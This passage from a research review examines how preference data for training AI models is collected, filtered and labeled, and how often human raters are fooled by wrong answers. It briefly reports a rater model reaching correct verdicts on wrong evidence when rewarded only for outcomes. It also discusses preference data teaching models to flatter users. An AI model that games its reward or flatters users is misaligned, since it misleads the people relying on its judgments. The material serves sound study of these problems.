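Editing removes irrelevant differences before anyone compares the answers. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave these differences in and train an automated rater to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Errors of fact or reasoning are material, while length and formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them. The rater then writes criteria based on the material differences, judges both answers by each criterion, and picks a winner.

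The training pairs were ordinary preference data. A larger language model wrote example judgments, and the team kept those that picked the same winner as the original label. The larger model wrote the criteria from the question and the list of differences, without access to the answers, so it could not tailor the criteria to an answer it already favored. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the rater only when it picked the right winner. The reward was proportional to how well the rater's differences and criteria matched those in the reference judgment.

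The team also ran the second stage with a reward only for picking the right winner. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but on RM-Bench it fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The rate of correct verdicts that the rater reached without the right evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, that rate was 5.1%, and accuracy was 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. The right evidence means the differences that another language model listed, so these rates depend on that model's judgment.

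A human rater can also pick the correct answer for a bad reason, such as its length. Researchers who use sampled partners could ask raters to mark the passage that decided their choice, then count how many correct choices were based on the error in the wrong answer.

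## The pairs raters see in real preference labeling

Several developers have described how they collect the pairs their raters compare and which pairs they throw away. A study meant to predict errors in preference data has to imitate both steps.

### Where the two answers come from

For Llama 3, Meta had people hold conversations with its models and compare two answers at each turn. The answers came from two different models, which could differ in their training data and methods. Raters picked the better answer and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels and discarded pairs of similar answers. It collected new comparisons in each of six rounds, always with its latest models.

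*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs. Two of 17 models, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, answered each prompt. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but raters could say that neither answer was valid, and the team removed any pair that received such a vote. The team then kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. It averaged the three, rounded the result, and excluded pairs that came out at zero from reward model training.

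Under these rules, the three remaining raters picked the same answer in every pair that reaches training. Two raters who prefer different answers can stay within two points of each other only if one chose −1 and the other 1, and averages of such ratings always round to zero.

The Chinese company Baichuan filters its pairs before raters see them, according to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its three best models produce five answers to each prompt, and a rough filter removes answers that share too many words. Automated raters score the rest, and the team drops prompts whose answers all score high or all score about the same. People then rank and score the remaining answers and highlight factual and logical errors. For some mathematics and reasoning questions with known answers, Baichuan uses the automated scores and no human raters.

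Other projects require raters to pick a winner. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared long research reports and could not call a tie. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the winner.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the need to compare the current model's own outputs as one of the two main challenges of preference data. Developers therefore keep replacing the models that write the pairs, and a partner sampled from last year's model may no longer match what raters see.

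### Near-identical answers

Baichuan's filter for shared words would probably remove most edited pairs. In the anthem example, the wrong answer and its edited partner share 54 of 57 words.

Labeling projects do produce near-copies when raters also edit, but only after the raters have chosen. For Llama 3, raters could rewrite the answer they had just preferred, or tell the model how to improve it. This gave Meta some triples ranked edited, chosen, rejected. The edited answer ranks first on the assumption that the edit was an improvement, so nobody has to compare it with the chosen one. If a wrong answer fooled a rater into rejecting a correct one, the rater would presumably polish the wrong answer and leave the error in. The triple would then rank two wrong answers above the correct one.

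For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had one group write feedback on model answers and a different group edit the answers to follow it. The team excluded answers that most reviewers had called perfectly helpful, because they left nothing to improve, and answers that most had called not helpful, because they needed complete rewriting. It ended up with 14,461 edited answers.

Few of these edited answers are minimal corrections. Edited code answers were on average 782 characters longer than the originals, probably because editors added comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases. Edited answers to general questions were only 34 characters longer on average, but the change in length had a standard deviation of 758 characters, and the answers averaged 1,715. Some editors ignored the feedback at first and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits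 usually shortened the answers, and the team suggests that deleting text is easier than writing it. Editors in a rater study may take the same shortcut unless someone tells them exactly which error to fix and checks the result.

Researchers could still use the HelpSteer3 data in a rater study, since it is public and its errors are natural. They could pick the edits that fixed a factual error by changing a few words, then show raters each original beside its edit. As with the reported bugs in the CriticGPT study, though, the set would include only errors that someone had noticed.

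### Votes on public arenas

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad." According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the ranking. Companies can enter unreleased models under codenames, and Arena shares de-identified conversations with those companies.

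*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. About a third named no winner; 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were marked "both are bad." Fourteen pairs of unchanged models received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

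Voters therefore became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. This is a reason to use pairs rather than single answers in rater studies. The acceptance rates that Wen's team measured could fall within a year as raters become stricter, while a fooling rate should be more stable. But Chen and his coauthors did not know which answers were correct, so they could not test this directly.

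Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from the same website. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest questions, and also on the most objective ones. They suggest that both models usually get easy questions right and tend to give the same answer when only one is possible. The gap in overall strength between the two models hardly affected how often they drew, although *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found more ties between evenly matched models. Real pairs may therefore differ least on questions with a clear right answer, which suit a fooling study best.

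Arena conversations can also continue after a vote. LMArena (2025), describing a release of 140,000 conversations, explains that two new models then take over and both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of the votes come from later turns. If a wrong answer wins, both of the next answers start from it and may repeat the error. If both do, the voter has no correct answer to choose. A study that uses only single questions leaves this situation out.

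The French website Compar:IA mixes several kinds of pair. In the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed, which excluded ties, the website had drawn both models at random in 72% of cases, users had picked the models in 19%, and the website had deliberately matched a large model with a small one in 8%. Style also affected which answer won. With everything else they measured held constant, a difference of one standard deviation raised an answer's odds of winning by 16.8% for vocabulary variety, 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length.

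The three effects add up to 0.34 in log-odds. If correctness is worth 1, as in the earlier examples, and the sampled partner is one standard deviation worse on all three features, the fooling rate rises from 27% to 34%. The invented style gap of 0.8 gave 45%. The measured features alone don't produce a gap that large, but real gaps may reach it because tone and completeness also differ.

### Pairs with one correct answer

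Many real pairs have two correct answers or two wrong ones, and a fooling rate excludes them. Suppose two models answer factual questions correctly 90% and 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both answers are right in 63% of pairs, both are wrong in 3%, and only one is right in 34%. If the weaker model also misses every question that the stronger one misses, the share with only one right answer falls to 20%. With shares of 20% to 34%, a fooling rate of 45% means that raters prefer a wrong answer to a correct one in 9 to 15% of all pairs.

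This share should rise when Baichuan removes prompts that all its models answer well and when NVIDIA removes pairs in which a rater finds neither answer valid. But NVIDIA's filter also removes pairs with only one right answer if a rater wrongly rejects both.

Data on sycophancy shows how often real pairs lack the difference an experiment is about. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claims. The datasets included HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons made by crowd workers for Anthropic, and Community Alignment, which contains comparisons from people in five countries.

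| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The middle column, which the team calls ties, covers pairs whose two answers the grader found equally agreeable. Raters still chose one answer from each of these pairs, and agreement with the user cannot explain that choice. Among the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

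Agreeing is also often correct. For true factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and her coauthors conclude that preference data teaches flattery only in certain mixtures of users, claims and instructions.

This does not contradict the experiment by Sharma's team, in which every pair set a truthful response against one that agreed with the user. Such pairs are less common in ordinary preference data, and their number varies. Constructed pairs can be used to measure which response raters choose when truth and agreement conflict, but only real data shows how often that conflict occurs.

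A sampled partner is therefore closer to practice than an edited one, but only if it comes from the right source. Researchers would need two versions of the same developer's model to imitate the Llama 3 project, and models of very different sizes to imitate HelpSteer3. Pairs sampled from a single model match neither project, though they resemble the InstructGPT comparisons more closely. Researchers should also apply the developer's filters to their results. If the developer trains only on strong preferences, they should measure the fooling rate among strong preferences, so raters have to record how strongly they prefer an answer.

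### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs on which raters preferred different answers, excluding those where every preference was slight. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3. They read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per disagreement.

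| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Refusals caused much of the rest in MultiPref.

An edited pair removes most of these causes of disagreement, so raters who still disagree probably differ in what they know or how carefully they read. Votes on edited pairs will therefore look more consistent than votes in ordinary preference data.

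Filtering hides much of the disagreement. Wang's team reports an agreement score of 0.89 for the HelpSteer3 preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. Zhang's team, which kept all ratings, found 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. The raters' tasks also differed, so filtering does not explain the whole gap.

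How a project combines raters' votes affects how many wrong labels reach training. The table assumes that three raters judge each pair and that a wrong answer fools each of them independently with the same probability.

| Chance that one rater is fooled | Wrong labels, majority vote | Wrong labels, unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 18% | 5% |
| 45% | 43% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% | 77% |

Combining votes removes errors that fool a minority of raters and makes errors that fool most of them more common. A popular misconception, such as the belief that Key wrote the anthem's music, would pass any of these filters. An average fooling rate of 27% could come from a few questions that fool nearly everyone, and filtering cannot fix those. Researchers should therefore report the rate for each pair as well as the average.

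### How firm a single rater's choice is

Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own questions. Both answers came from the same model, which had access to facts about the user for only one of them. Three days later, ten of the raters judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. That difference could be chance, since there were only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, but it led the researchers to test their models only on strong preferences.

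A rater who picks the same answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with their earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which matches the retest result. A fooling rate of 27% could therefore mean that about a quarter of raters always fall for the wrong answer, or that every rater falls for it about a quarter of the time. Showing some pairs to the same raters again after a few days would help distinguish these cases, though raters may remember an edited pair more easily because its two answers differ in one conspicuous place.

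Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed only one answer, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, raters did not object in their explanation. One person had chosen an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with Venus, the morning star. After the swap, that person praised the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, for its "specific and accurate information."

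Asking raters for their reasons afterward can be misleading, because a rater can give a sensible explanation for a choice they did not make. Researchers who want to know which passage decided a choice should have raters mark it while both answers are still on the screen. The experiment does not show that the original choices were random, since the raters no longer had both answers in front of them and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. In all, 40% of participants showed some sign of noticing the swap.

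Wu left out nearly identical pairs, so the experiment did not cover edited pairs. Swaps would probably be even harder to notice in edited pairs, since the rejected answer would contain almost every word of the chosen one. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Ordinary quality checks may not reveal bad labels. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random before training reward models, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Which labels were reversed mattered more. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps changed that model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the pairs with the widest gaps. Pairs in which the wrong answer sounds nearly as good as the correct one are likely to have narrow gaps.

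Inconsistent raters can shift majority verdicts as well as add random noise. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a preference dataset in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether the content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some projects try to catch careless votes as they arrive. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed this and other checks.

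Raters also do better work when they can look things up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared three ways of labeling by how well reward models trained on the labels performed. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and a description of the task raised the gain to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and strong language models raised it to 3.2. The HelpSteer3 raters could search the internet but not use language models. A rater with a search engine could settle the choice between Key and Smith in seconds, so a fooling rate measured on raters without one is a poor guide to a project that provides one, whichever partner the researchers use.
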